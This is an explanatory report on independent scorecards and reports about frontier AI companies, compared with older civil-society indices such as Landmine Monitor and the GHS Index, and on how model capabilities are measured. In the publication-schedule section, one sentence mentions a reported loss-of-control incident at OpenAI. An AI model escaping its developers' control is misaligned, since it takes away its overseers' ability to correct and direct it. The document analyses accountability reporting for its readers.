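# Independent annual reports on frontier AI: capabilities, incidents and safety practice

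## What these reports are and who publishes them

Independent reports on frontier AI are recurring publications in which non-profits and university groups describe what the most capable AI systems can do, what has gone wrong with them, and how their developers manage the risks. People call these reports annual, though some come out twice a year and others at irregular intervals. The oldest of the main ones, Stanford University's AI Index, dates from 2017. Reports that score companies by name began in October 2023.

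Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. The group changes, so every publisher needs a rule for which companies to include. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, started from a public leaderboard of 11 April 2026 and looked at which companies kept investing in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. FLI chose nine companies. It kept DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten at the time, and added Mistral, the only European company.

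Two kinds of company document supply much of the evidence. A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. It sets out which capabilities would count as dangerous, what the company would do if it found them, and who decides. Companies have their own names for these frameworks, such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

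An index is a report that combines indicators into comparable scores or ranks. An indicator is one question or measure, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find safety flaws in its models. A domain is a group of indicators that receives its own grade.

The publishers covered here are non-profits, campaign groups and university groups that have no government mandate and work outside the companies they report on. This definition excludes some well-known publications. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) is excluded because Nathan Benaich, who wrote it, invests in AI companies. Also excluded is the public tracker of model hazards that the safety start-up Gray Swan opened in December 2026. Gray Swan pays for those evaluations itself, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, but it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models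 it tests. Stanford HAI fits the definition less clearly than other publishers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the AI Index as an independent initiative, but people with posts at Anthropic, Google and Salesforce sit on the steering committee.

### Why outsiders report at all

Most of what the public knows about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, who run most of the tests, write the system cards, draft the safety frameworks and decide when to change those frameworks.

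A company's account can be accurate without making clear what the company will do. Stelling and colleagues, who did their study at the French non-profit SaferAI, found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" used even for actions as large as pausing development, and often could not tell who would have the final say. Companies also revised their frameworks without a log of changes, which makes it hard to tell a sensible update from a weaker promise. The study scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, while a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among its peers would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues grant that low scores may be natural in so young a field, but the gap between 18% and 54% is harder to excuse because the better practices already appear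 in other AI companies' frameworks. A reader would have to compare the frameworks to find this gap.

Governments have begun to require some of this information. California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act must give their frameworks to the EU AI Office, but this does not make the frameworks public. These requirements are new and cover only some of the relevant information, and someone still has to compare the documents that developers produce.

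Outsiders also face a problem, because they depend on the same documents. The Future of Life Institute states that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its evidence is mostly public company material, supplemented by journalism, benchmark results and survey answers. An outside report is therefore useful less for inside information than for asking every company the same questions in each edition. This let the institute's reviewers point out in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to danger thresholds.

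### Three kinds of report

Graded scorecards rate each company. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, FLI gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts used it to assign letter grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. SaferAI also scores companies, using percentages. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives developers up to 100 points for what they disclose about their foundation models, Stanford's term for large models that others can adapt to many uses. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, one indicator in the first edition was whether a developer disclosed the wages it paid for data labour. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rated companies on their work to avert catastrophic risks.

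These scorecards measure different things, so their rankings can differ without contradicting each other. SaferAI grades what a company has written in its framework. The FMTI grades how much a company discloses, regardless of whether the practices disclosed are good. FLI's panel grades a broad mix of practice, policy and public conduct. A company can therefore score well on the FMTI with a mediocre safety programme, or poorly with a good one it says little about. Anthropic leads both SaferAI's 2025 study (with 34%) and FLI's index but is in the middle of the FMTI. IBM leads the FMTI with 95 points and is not among the nine companies FLI grades.

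A compilation of data gathers figures, many of them from other sources, without grading anyone. The AI Index is the largest. Its 2026 edition has nine chapters, on subjects from research and technical performance to public opinion, and the edition's web page, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), offers the underlying data for download. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harm from AI systems, is also a compilation. Some compilations consist of text, such as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in which the research non-profit METR sets out what safety frameworks have in common without scoring them. Compilations still involve judgement, for example about how to present a figure. The AI Index puts the rise in documented incidents, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, under the heading that responsible AI "is not keeping pace with AI capability".

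In an expert synthesis, specialists review the research literature and describe what it supports and where it is limited. The main example, the International AI Safety Report, comes from outside civil society. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that they had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. It is included here for comparison because it shows how much standing a report can get from a government mandate, which no civil society body has.

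### The main publications

| Publication | Kind | Publisher and backing | First edition | Frequency | Subject | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Scorecard | Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that takes donations | December 2024 | Twice a year | Safety practice of nine companies | Summer 2026 (July) |
| SaferAI ratings | Scorecard | SaferAI, a French non-profit | October 2024 | Irregular | Published safety frameworks | July 2026 |
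| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Scorecard | Stanford, with researchers from Princeton, MIT and UC Berkeley | October 2023 | Irregular | What developers disclose | December 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Scorecard | Zach Stein-Perlman, an individual | 2024 | No fixed schedule | Companies' work against catastrophic risks | Last updated 15 September 2025 |
| AI Index | Compilation | Stanford HAI, with supporting partners; companies supply some of the data | 2017 | Yearly | AI research, industry, policy and opinion | April 2026 |
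| AI Incident Database | Compilation | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | 2020 | Continuous | Reports of harm from AI systems | Continuous |
| International AI Safety Report (for comparison) | Synthesis | Expert group with a mandate from governments | January 2025 | Yearly | Evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards | February 2026 |

Two of these might have had a new edition by the end of 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its last winter index on 2 December 2025, the date on its press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). On 2 December 2026, FLI still listed the Summer 2026 edition on its home page, and its newsletter had announced no successor. The current grades therefore rest on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The newsletter issue that announced these grades also reported a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI,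 which came too late to be included in them.

The FMTI has strayed further from a yearly schedule. Its second edition came about half a year after the first, and its third came nineteen months after that. In mid-October 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame still reported the third edition as the latest (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026). AI Lab Watch has had no update since September 2025, according to FLI, which illustrates the risk of a project depending on one person.

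### Four tests of a reference point

A report is a reference point when others, including its publisher's opponents, use it as a shared source of fact. Readers can check for four signs of this: opponents cite the report, laws or official bodies use it, the companies it assesses engage with it, and other researchers build on its data. Press coverage is not one of these signs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered FLI's summer grades in some detail, but a newsroom can report a ranking once and never rely on it again.

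Citation by opponents needs care as a test, because companies will quote any ranking they lead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* calls a capability index from the firm Artificial Analysis "the independent scorecard both companies cite", referring to Anthropic and Google, which had just swapped places at the top. That is some evidence in the index's favour, since two rivals accept the same measure, but neither is an opponent of Artificial Analysis. The test is harder for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) because it also campaigns. Its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which refers to AI that builds better AI, appeared on 18 November, four months after FLI's own index had ranked Anthropic first. A citation would count if it came from someone who thinks that campaign is wrong but still uses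 the grades, or from a company quoting a figure to its own disadvantage.

A publication meets the test of official use when a statute, regulator or official report names it or relies on its numbers. For its 2026 edition, FLI set its indicators beside California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's Code of Practice so that reviewers could see which duties companies already face. This does not count as official use, because the report is drawing on the law. The International AI Safety Report has had official standing from the start because governments ordered it, so it offers little guidance on how a non-profit might earn the same standing.

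Five of the nine companies answered FLI's 35-question survey for the Summer 2026 edition: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The FMTI team asks each company for a full report on its own disclosures. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of contacted companies agreed in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. Comparing FLI's list with Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in both exercises. Anthropic answered FLI's survey but left the FMTI team to write its report. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI took part in neither.

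A company's reply to FLI's survey is only modest evidence that it respects the index. Answering the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators, so a company has a reason to reply even if it thinks little of the index. A company would show more respect by contesting a score with new evidence, or by changing a policy and citing the report as the reason.

The publishers already commonly reuse each other's work. FLI takes the indicators for its safety frameworks domain, and the evidence behind them, from SaferAI. It also uses AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research, which it had to update. Academic publication also makes reuse easier. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presented the third FMTI as a research paper, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026, which gives other scholars a stable version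 to cite and criticise.

Reuse makes the reports' findings less independent. SaferAI's study and FLI's panel both ranked Anthropic's safety framework first. FLI's reviewers did their own grading, but they used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Citing the two results as separate confirmations therefore counts some of the same material twice.

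## How earlier civil society reports became references or failed to

Reports that score AI companies have existed only since 2023, too short a time to tell whether people who distrust the publishers will come to rely on the results. Campaigners and researchers have published similar reports on landmines, corruption, medicines, digital rights and epidemics since the 1990s. Some became standard sources, and others ran into trouble. The World Bank's Doing Business report is a useful contrast because an intergovernmental bank published it and it still ended in scandal.

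### Landmine Monitor

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental groups, spent its early years pushing for a treaty against antipersonnel mines. Governments agreed on one in 1997. The campaign then created Landmine Monitor to make sure that they kept to it. An edition has come out every year since 1999, when the treaty entered into force.

The Monitor's method follows from the treaty, which bans members from using, stockpiling, producing or transferring the mines and requires them to clear mined land, destroy their stocks and help victims. The Monitor tracks compliance with these duties, documents new use of mines and counts casualties. According to Common Dreams, the 27th edition counted at least 1,945 people killed and 4,325 injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2024, the highest toll since 2020. The total since 1999 is 165,724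 people, including 4,225 whose survival is unknown and whom the Monitor lists separately.

Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2023* (2023) calls the project "the de facto monitoring regime" for the mine treaty and the later treaty on cluster munitions. The claim is plausible. Governments, UN agencies and the Red Cross work with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines on compliance problems, according to *Landmine Monitor 2019* (2019). Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* (2025) notes that the 2025 edition came out on the day the mine treaty's members opened their meeting in Geneva. But all this evidence comes from the campaign's side, and the publisher may have chosen that date itself.

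The ICBL openly takes sides. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) states the ICBL's commitment to the treaty as the best way to end the use of mines. The campaign's hopes also affect the writing. The 2019 edition refers to "inexorable progress toward a mine-free world". In June 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began to withdraw from the treaty, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Use of Landmines Spreads*, and Ukraine announced that it would suspend its membership. "Inexorable" was wrong, but the 2019 edition's casualty counts did not depend on it, so a defence ministry that thinks the ban naive could still use them.

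The Monitor's best defence against the charge of bias is that governments themselves accepted the standard it applies. If the Monitor reports that a member has missed a deadline for clearing mines, the member can dispute the fact, but it cannot claim that campaigners invented the duty. This probably matters more than neutrality would. It also means that the Monitor loses some of its influence over any state that leaves the treaty.

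### Corruption Perceptions Index

Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation in Berlin, publishes an index that scores countries on how corrupt informed people think their public sectors are. It has no treaty text to check countries against and no direct count of bribes. The 31st edition, *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026), appeared on 10 February 2026.

Transparency International compiles the index from other institutions' ratings rather than running its own survey. According to its methodology, the 2025 edition used 13 sources from 12 institutions. A source qualifies only if it scores many countries on one scale, takes its ratings from country experts or business people, and is repeated at least every two years.

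These sources use different scales, so the next step is to make them comparable. Suppose a source gives a country the rating x, and let m and s be the mean and the standard deviation of ratings in a reference year. The standardised rating is

z = (x − m) / s

which shows how far the country stands from the average, in units of the usual spread. Transparency International converts the result to a scale from 0 (most corrupt) to 100 (cleanest) and combines the sources into one score.

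The reference year matters to anyone who follows a country over time. If the mean and standard deviation (m and s) came from the current year, a country's score could rise merely because other countries got worse. Transparency International's *The ABCs of the CPI* explains that, to prevent this, the calculation always uses the 2012 values. As a result, scores from before 2012 cannot be compared with later ones.

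Critics of the Corruption Perceptions Index object mainly that it measures perceptions. These can lag behind events or move in the wrong direction. For example, a government that starts prosecuting ministers may look more corrupt than one that leaves them alone. Experts may also base their opinions partly on the previous year's index. Our World in Data, a research site that republishes the scores, lists private-sector corruption, tax fraud, money laundering and citizens' own experiences among the things the index does not measure.

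The usual defence is that corruption is hidden, so a count of convictions would measure the police and courts as much as the crime. Our World in Data adds that independent audits have confirmed the method's validity and reliability. An audit can establish that the organisation combines its sources soundly, but showing that the experts are right is much harder. Our World in Data also warns that a change of one or two points is generally not statistically significant, so small yearly moves in the ranking deserve little attention.

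Despite these limits, the index is a reference in the everyday sense. The European Commission, for instance, quotes its scores in yearly reports on the rule of law in member states. Convenience is surely part of the reason, since anyone can download the full results, with each country's history, and reprint them under an open licence without asking. But some of the underlying ratings belong to private firms, and Transparency International (2025) is not allowed to share the original scores with the public. Outsiders can therefore check how the organisation combines the rescaled figures but cannot fully check the rescaling.

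### Two rankings of companies

The older reports most similar to the AI scorecards rank companies by name. The Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch non-profit, assesses what large drug companies do to get their products to people in poorer countries. Its *Access to Medicine Index 2024* (2024) covers 20 companies.

The foundation reviews its method before each edition. For the 2024 edition, it interviewed more than 100 people in global health and had an expert review committee of eleven (Access to Medicine Foundation, *Access to Medicine Index 2024 Methodology*, 2023). According to an outside review of the index, *Addendum January 2025* (2025), 21% of the people consulted came from the pharmaceutical industry, the largest share, compared with 18% from international organisations and 15% from non-governmental organisations.

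Letting companies help set the standards they are judged by is an obvious concern, but it has some advantages. Companies know which data they can produce, and one that has argued over an indicator will find it harder to dismiss the result as ignorant. Four fifths of the people consulted also came from outside the companies. Still, a critic would want to know whose suggestions the foundation adopted, which the consultation percentages do not show.

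The foundation also raises its standards over time. In 2022, when many companies scored highly on an indicator, it took this as a sign that the standard might need to rise. Raising standards helps the ranking distinguish between companies, but it makes editions harder to compare, because a company that changes nothing can lose points.

Companies take notice of the Access to Medicine Index. Williams reports in *Novartis takes the top spot in 2024 Access to Medicine Index* that Novartis took first place in 2024 from GSK, which had held it for 16 years, and that the chief executive of Novartis cited the ranking in a press release. A winner's press release is weak evidence, and the list of funders is slightly stronger. It includes the British and Dutch governments, several foundations and two investment firms, Stewart Investors and AXA Investment Managers, which suggests that some shareholders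 want the information enough to help pay for it.

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) has had more trouble with funding and institutional homes. Rebecca MacKinnon founded it to score technology and telecommunications companies on how they treat free expression and privacy, with scoring tied to international human rights standards. The index covers more than 300 aspects of company policy. *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* reports seven editions, "vigorous engagement" by companies, and researchers and activists in more than 40 countries who have adapted the index to local conditions. The engagement is RDR's own description, and the adaptations are better evidence of the index's standing because other people spent time on them.

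RDR began inside New America, a US think tank, and moved on 1 January 2024 to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies in many industries (World Benchmarking Alliance, *Transition of Ranking Digital Rights from New America to the World Benchmarking*). The Ford Foundation gave the alliance a one-year grant of $200,000 to absorb the project (Ford Foundation, *World Benchmarking Alliance Foundation*, 2023). In April 2025, RDR scored the big platforms for the first time in three years (World Benchmarking Alliance, *Ranking Digital Rights Index*, 2025). Generative AI had spread across the industry in the meantime, so the index published no new scores for the platforms while they were changing fastest.

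About two years after joining the alliance, RDR left it and became an independent initiative. Another non-profit, Superbloom Design, is now its fiscal sponsor, handling money and administration for a project that has no legal entity of its own. The team describes accountability groups struggling to keep operating and facing pressure to accept corporate funding or lower their standards, but it does not say that a shortage of money forced the move.

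Like RDR, the Aid Transparency Index ran into trouble. It has tracked how openly donors report their spending every two years since 2012, but its 2026 edition seemed unlikely to go ahead because its publisher could not find funding. Devex's *How the Aid Transparency Index rose from the dead* recounts how the index was revived. The two cases suggest that even a team and a decade of editions give a report limited protection.

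### Global Health Security Index

Unlike most scorecards, the Global Health Security (GHS) Index was tested against events, within months of its launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security launched it on 24 October 2019 to measure how ready countries were for epidemics. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) describes the method. Over a year, 110 researchers at the Economist Intelligence Unit answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries. They used only public information, and governments could check the data.

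The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and the publishers' main conclusion was that no country was fully prepared. The United States came first with 83.5.

President Trump cited the ranking at a press conference on the coronavirus on 26 February 2020. "We're rated number one for being prepared," he said, according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by President Trump, Vice President Pence, and Members of the Coronavirus* (2020). The rank was correct, but he used it to argue that the country was "totally prepared", a claim the index's publishers had not made about any country.

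The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* replies that the United States' top rank did not mean it was adequately prepared. The country ranked 175th of 195 on access to healthcare and scored zero on public confidence in government. The reply is fair, but it also counts against the headline score. Readers can easily misread a total that puts a country first when it is near the bottom on access to care, and the publishers chose to rank countries by their totals.

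Researchers then began to compare the scores with deaths. They often report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. If preparedness saved lives, r should be negative, meaning that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found r = 0.31 for deaths per million, so better-rated countries had somewhat more deaths. In a regression covering deaths up to 1 July 2020, the score had no significant effect, but age did, with each extra percentage point of people aged 65 and over associated with a 10% higher death rate.

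Haider and colleagues also looked at how fast countries detected their first case. The number of travellers likely to bring the virus from China explained most of the differences, and the index added very little to that explanation. The index score did correlate strongly (r = 0.82) with the Joint External Evaluation, the World Health Organization's assessment of countries' readiness. Evidently, two measures of readiness can agree and still both fail to predict what happens. Another early study, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, reached the conclusion in its title for the wealthy countries of the OECD.

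These early results had serious weaknesses of their own. Countries with good laboratories find and record more of their COVID-19 deaths, so good surveillance can make their outcomes look worse. Rich countries also tend to have older populations, and the virus killed mostly older people. The results also depended on when they were measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom and found r = 0.52 early in the pandemic, no correlation by the end of 2020, and r = −0.55 by July 2021.

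Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both under-reporting and age, using data on 183 countries. To deal with under-reporting they used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, as the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation had estimated them for 2020 and 2021. To deal with age, they calculated how many people would have died if each age group had died at the US rate:

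ratio = excess deaths / Σ (US death rate in age group × country's population in that group)

A ratio above 1 means that a country did worse than the United States would have done with the same age structure. Before the age adjustment, the correlation between index score and excess mortality was 0.11, close to zero. After it, the correlation was −0.39, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to do better, as the publishers would have hoped. After adjusting for income, each 5 extra points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37).

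Ledesma and colleagues conclude that this confirms the value of preparedness, but their own checks leave more doubt. When they replaced the institute's death estimates with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relationship was no longer distinguishable from zero (0.07 and 0.01). They point out that these other estimates rely more on officially reported deaths, which is a reasonable ground for preferring the institute's, but the finding then depends on one group's model of uncounted deaths. NTI hosts the paper on its website, and several of the authors had worked on the index, so it would be valuable for an independent team to repeat the analysis.

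Another adjustment for incomplete data gave a result in the same direction as theirs. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found no link between preparedness scores and infections when using reported cases. With estimates that allowed for missing cases, a 10% higher score was associated with 13.5% fewer infections at 100 days after the first reported case.

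Among the index's categories, Ledesma and colleagues found the strongest correlation (−0.59) for "risk environment", which covers things like effective government, inequality and infrastructure. The health systems category had no significant correlation once they adjusted for income and the number of comparisons. The index may therefore mostly measure how well a country works in general.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 59 countries. Across all of them, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within the advanced economies, and within the emerging ones, the link was not significant in most years. Both groups were small, so the study could have missed a real but modest effect. Even so, the ranking encourages readers to compare similar countries, such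 as the United States with the Netherlands or New Zealand, and the evidence for such comparisons is poor. In the data that Ledesma and colleagues used, the top-ranked United States had only the 41st lowest death ratio among 57 high-income countries.

AI scorecards also compare a small group of similar organisations. They do not yet have anything like excess mortality to check the grades against.

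### Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a firm. Governments cared about the ranking, and some of the best evidence of this comes from its opponents. From 2014, a campaign of 280 organisations called for its abolition. The Oakland Institute's *A Landmark Victory* (2021) argues that the ranking pushed governments to dismantle labour rights and environmental safeguards to attract investors. Whether or not it is right about the harm, the seven-year length of the campaign is evidence that governments took the ranking seriously.

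In June 2020, people inside the World Bank reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions of *Doing Business*. Management paused the next report and ordered a series of reviews. On 16 September 2021, the World Bank (2021) announced that it would end the publication. The same day, its board released an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale (World Bank, *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018*, 2021).

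The investigators reviewed about 80,000 documents. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports their conclusion that the office of the bank's president, Jim Kim, had pressed for a change of method to raise China's score. One idea was to count Hong Kong as part of China. Devex's *The World Bank’s Doing Business scandal* reports that Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, later took over the effort. She approved changes to China's scores that staff could defend by pointing out that experts disagreed. Georgieva, who was head of the International Monetary Fund when the findings came out, said she fundamentally disagreed with them. LSE commentary notes that the investigators also strongly criticised Simeon Djankov, one of the report's three founders, over the 2020 edition.

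The alleged manipulation involved choosing the more favourable of two defensible expert answers. This leaves almost no trace in the published table, whereas merging Hong Kong's data into China's would have been visible to anyone who read the method. Any index that leaves room for judgement has this weakness, including one in which a panel awards letter grades. A publisher can reduce it by printing the evidence and reasons behind each score and logging every later change.

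A deeper problem with Doing Business was that the World Bank belongs to the governments it was ranking. Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) describes how governments pressured bank officials, who then pressured the researchers. A small non-profit has no member states to please, though it may have donors. It also lacks some of the bank's protections. Bank staff could take their concerns to an internal office, and the board paid for an outside inquiry and published the result. At an organisation of ten people, a complaint about a changed score may go to the person who changed it.

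### The four tests applied

| Report | Opponents cite it | Laws or official bodies use it | Those assessed engage | Other researchers build on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine Monitor | No clear case | Yes in practice, by its own account | Yes, through work on treaty compliance | Possible, with casualty records since 1999 |
| Corruption Perceptions Index | No clear case | Yes, for example the European Commission | Little, since governments supply no answers | Yes, with open data and republication |
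| Access to Medicine Index | Weak: the winner quoted it | Two governments fund it, which is not the same as use | Yes, including in the design of the method | An outside review exists |
| Ranking Digital Rights | No clear case | No clear case | Yes, by its own account | Yes, with adaptations in over 40 countries |
| GHS Index | Weak: a president quoted his country's first place | Informal, at a White House briefing | Governments could check their data | Yes, including by its critics |
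| Doing Business | Campaigners attacked its influence | Yes, with governments changing rules | Yes, to the point of pressure on scores | Yes, by economists |

No report clearly passes the first test. Some opponents may well quote these figures in parliamentary debates or court filings that nobody has collected, so the column is only weak evidence that they never do. It does suggest that officials and academics can start using a report long before its publisher's opponents quote it.

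Doing Business makes engagement look less reassuring. Governments were highly engaged with that ranking, and some of their engagement took the form of pressure. A company can likewise engage by answering a survey or by lobbying over its grade, and readers could tell which it did only from correspondence and a log of corrections.

Four features recur among the reports that people kept using. The first is a standard from outside the publisher, such as the mine treaty or the human rights norms behind RDR. The Corruption Perceptions Index has no such standard, so this feature cannot be essential. The index is the clearest example of the second and third features, a stable method and open data, because its calculation has stayed the same since 2012 and anyone can download the results. The fourth feature, local knowledge, is the most loosely defined, and includes Landmine Monitor's country profiles,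 the corruption index's ratings by country experts, and RDR's local adaptations.

The GHS Index had most of these features too. It used the same questions for every country, made its data downloadable and had a large research team. Researchers could test it thoroughly because it was open. Its ranking was still not a good guide to which countries would cope with a pandemic. These features seem to help a report get used, but they don't ensure that it measures the right thing.

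Five cases cannot support a much stronger conclusion than that. This section uses them because they are well known, and a report that had a treaty, local researchers and open data but was still forgotten would not have come to mind. Choosing other cases, such as Freedom House's ratings of political freedom, might have pointed to different features. With so few cases and so many differences between them, it would be easy to find another set of traits that fits equally well. A better test would follow every index launched in a given year for a decade. Until someone does that, the case for open data and a stable method rests mainly on the common-sense argument that they let a sceptic check a score and compare it with last year's.

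An outside standard is the hardest condition for AI reports to meet, because no treaty binds frontier developers. At most of the large companies, the nearest substitute is the company's own safety framework. A company can hardly dismiss its own promises as a campaigner's demands, so a publisher that checks companies against them has some of the authority that Landmine Monitor gets from a treaty. But a company can rewrite its promises much more easily than a state can leave a treaty, and several have already weakened theirs.

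## Reporting what frontier models can do

Many promises in companies' safety frameworks take effect only when a model reaches a certain level of capability, so anyone who wants to hold a company to them needs a way to measure what its models can do. A yearly report can print scores on single benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), combine many benchmarks into an index, or estimate the length of tasks a model can handle. Its compilers also have to decide whether to trust developers' own figures and whether one edition a year is enough.

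### How a yearly table ages

Scores on single benchmarks are the easiest results to report, but they go out of date fastest. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, and people can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A report that went to press in April would have said that frontier models could do almost nothing on this test, which was badly wrong by September.

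Newer models may have passed the September score since then. By late November, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Google had released Gemini Neon, as the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #196*.

Replacing old tests with harder ones also makes it impossible to draw a long trend, because scores on a new benchmark are not comparable with scores on the one it replaced, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The capability chapter in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers dozens of benchmarks, including separate ones for tax, corporate finance and case law. This is useful to a reader who wants to know about tax, but much less useful to someone who asks how far models have come overall since 2023.

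### Task length

The non-profit METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the easiest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. One of the hardest, which takes eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

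Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. Every model then tried every task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve of success against task length:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the length of task it completes half the time, because when t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 0.5.

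Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.7, using base-2 logarithms. A 15-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so p = σ(0.7 × 2), or about 80%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so p is about 20%. A model with a "one-hour horizon" therefore still fails about a fifth of 15-minute tasks. Its horizon at 80% success is a quarter of its horizon at 50%, which is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter. The horizon measures how long tasks take humans (t), not how long the model itself works.

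Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than the horizon of any one model, because if their tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long but the doubling time hardly changes. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports them. After allowing for uncertainty in the human times, it found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

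The choice of people matters even more. METR compared its regular maintainers with outside contractors on some software problems from its own projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that counts as one hour on this scale might therefore take someone who knows the code between 3 and 12 minutes.

Statisticians have also questioned whether equal steps on METR's chart mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a method that lets difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and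 look the same on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the plotted horizons have grown exponentially.

METR designed the measure to outlast single benchmarks, but it also ran short of difficult tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could do some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) highlights this range and quotes David Rein of METR, who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

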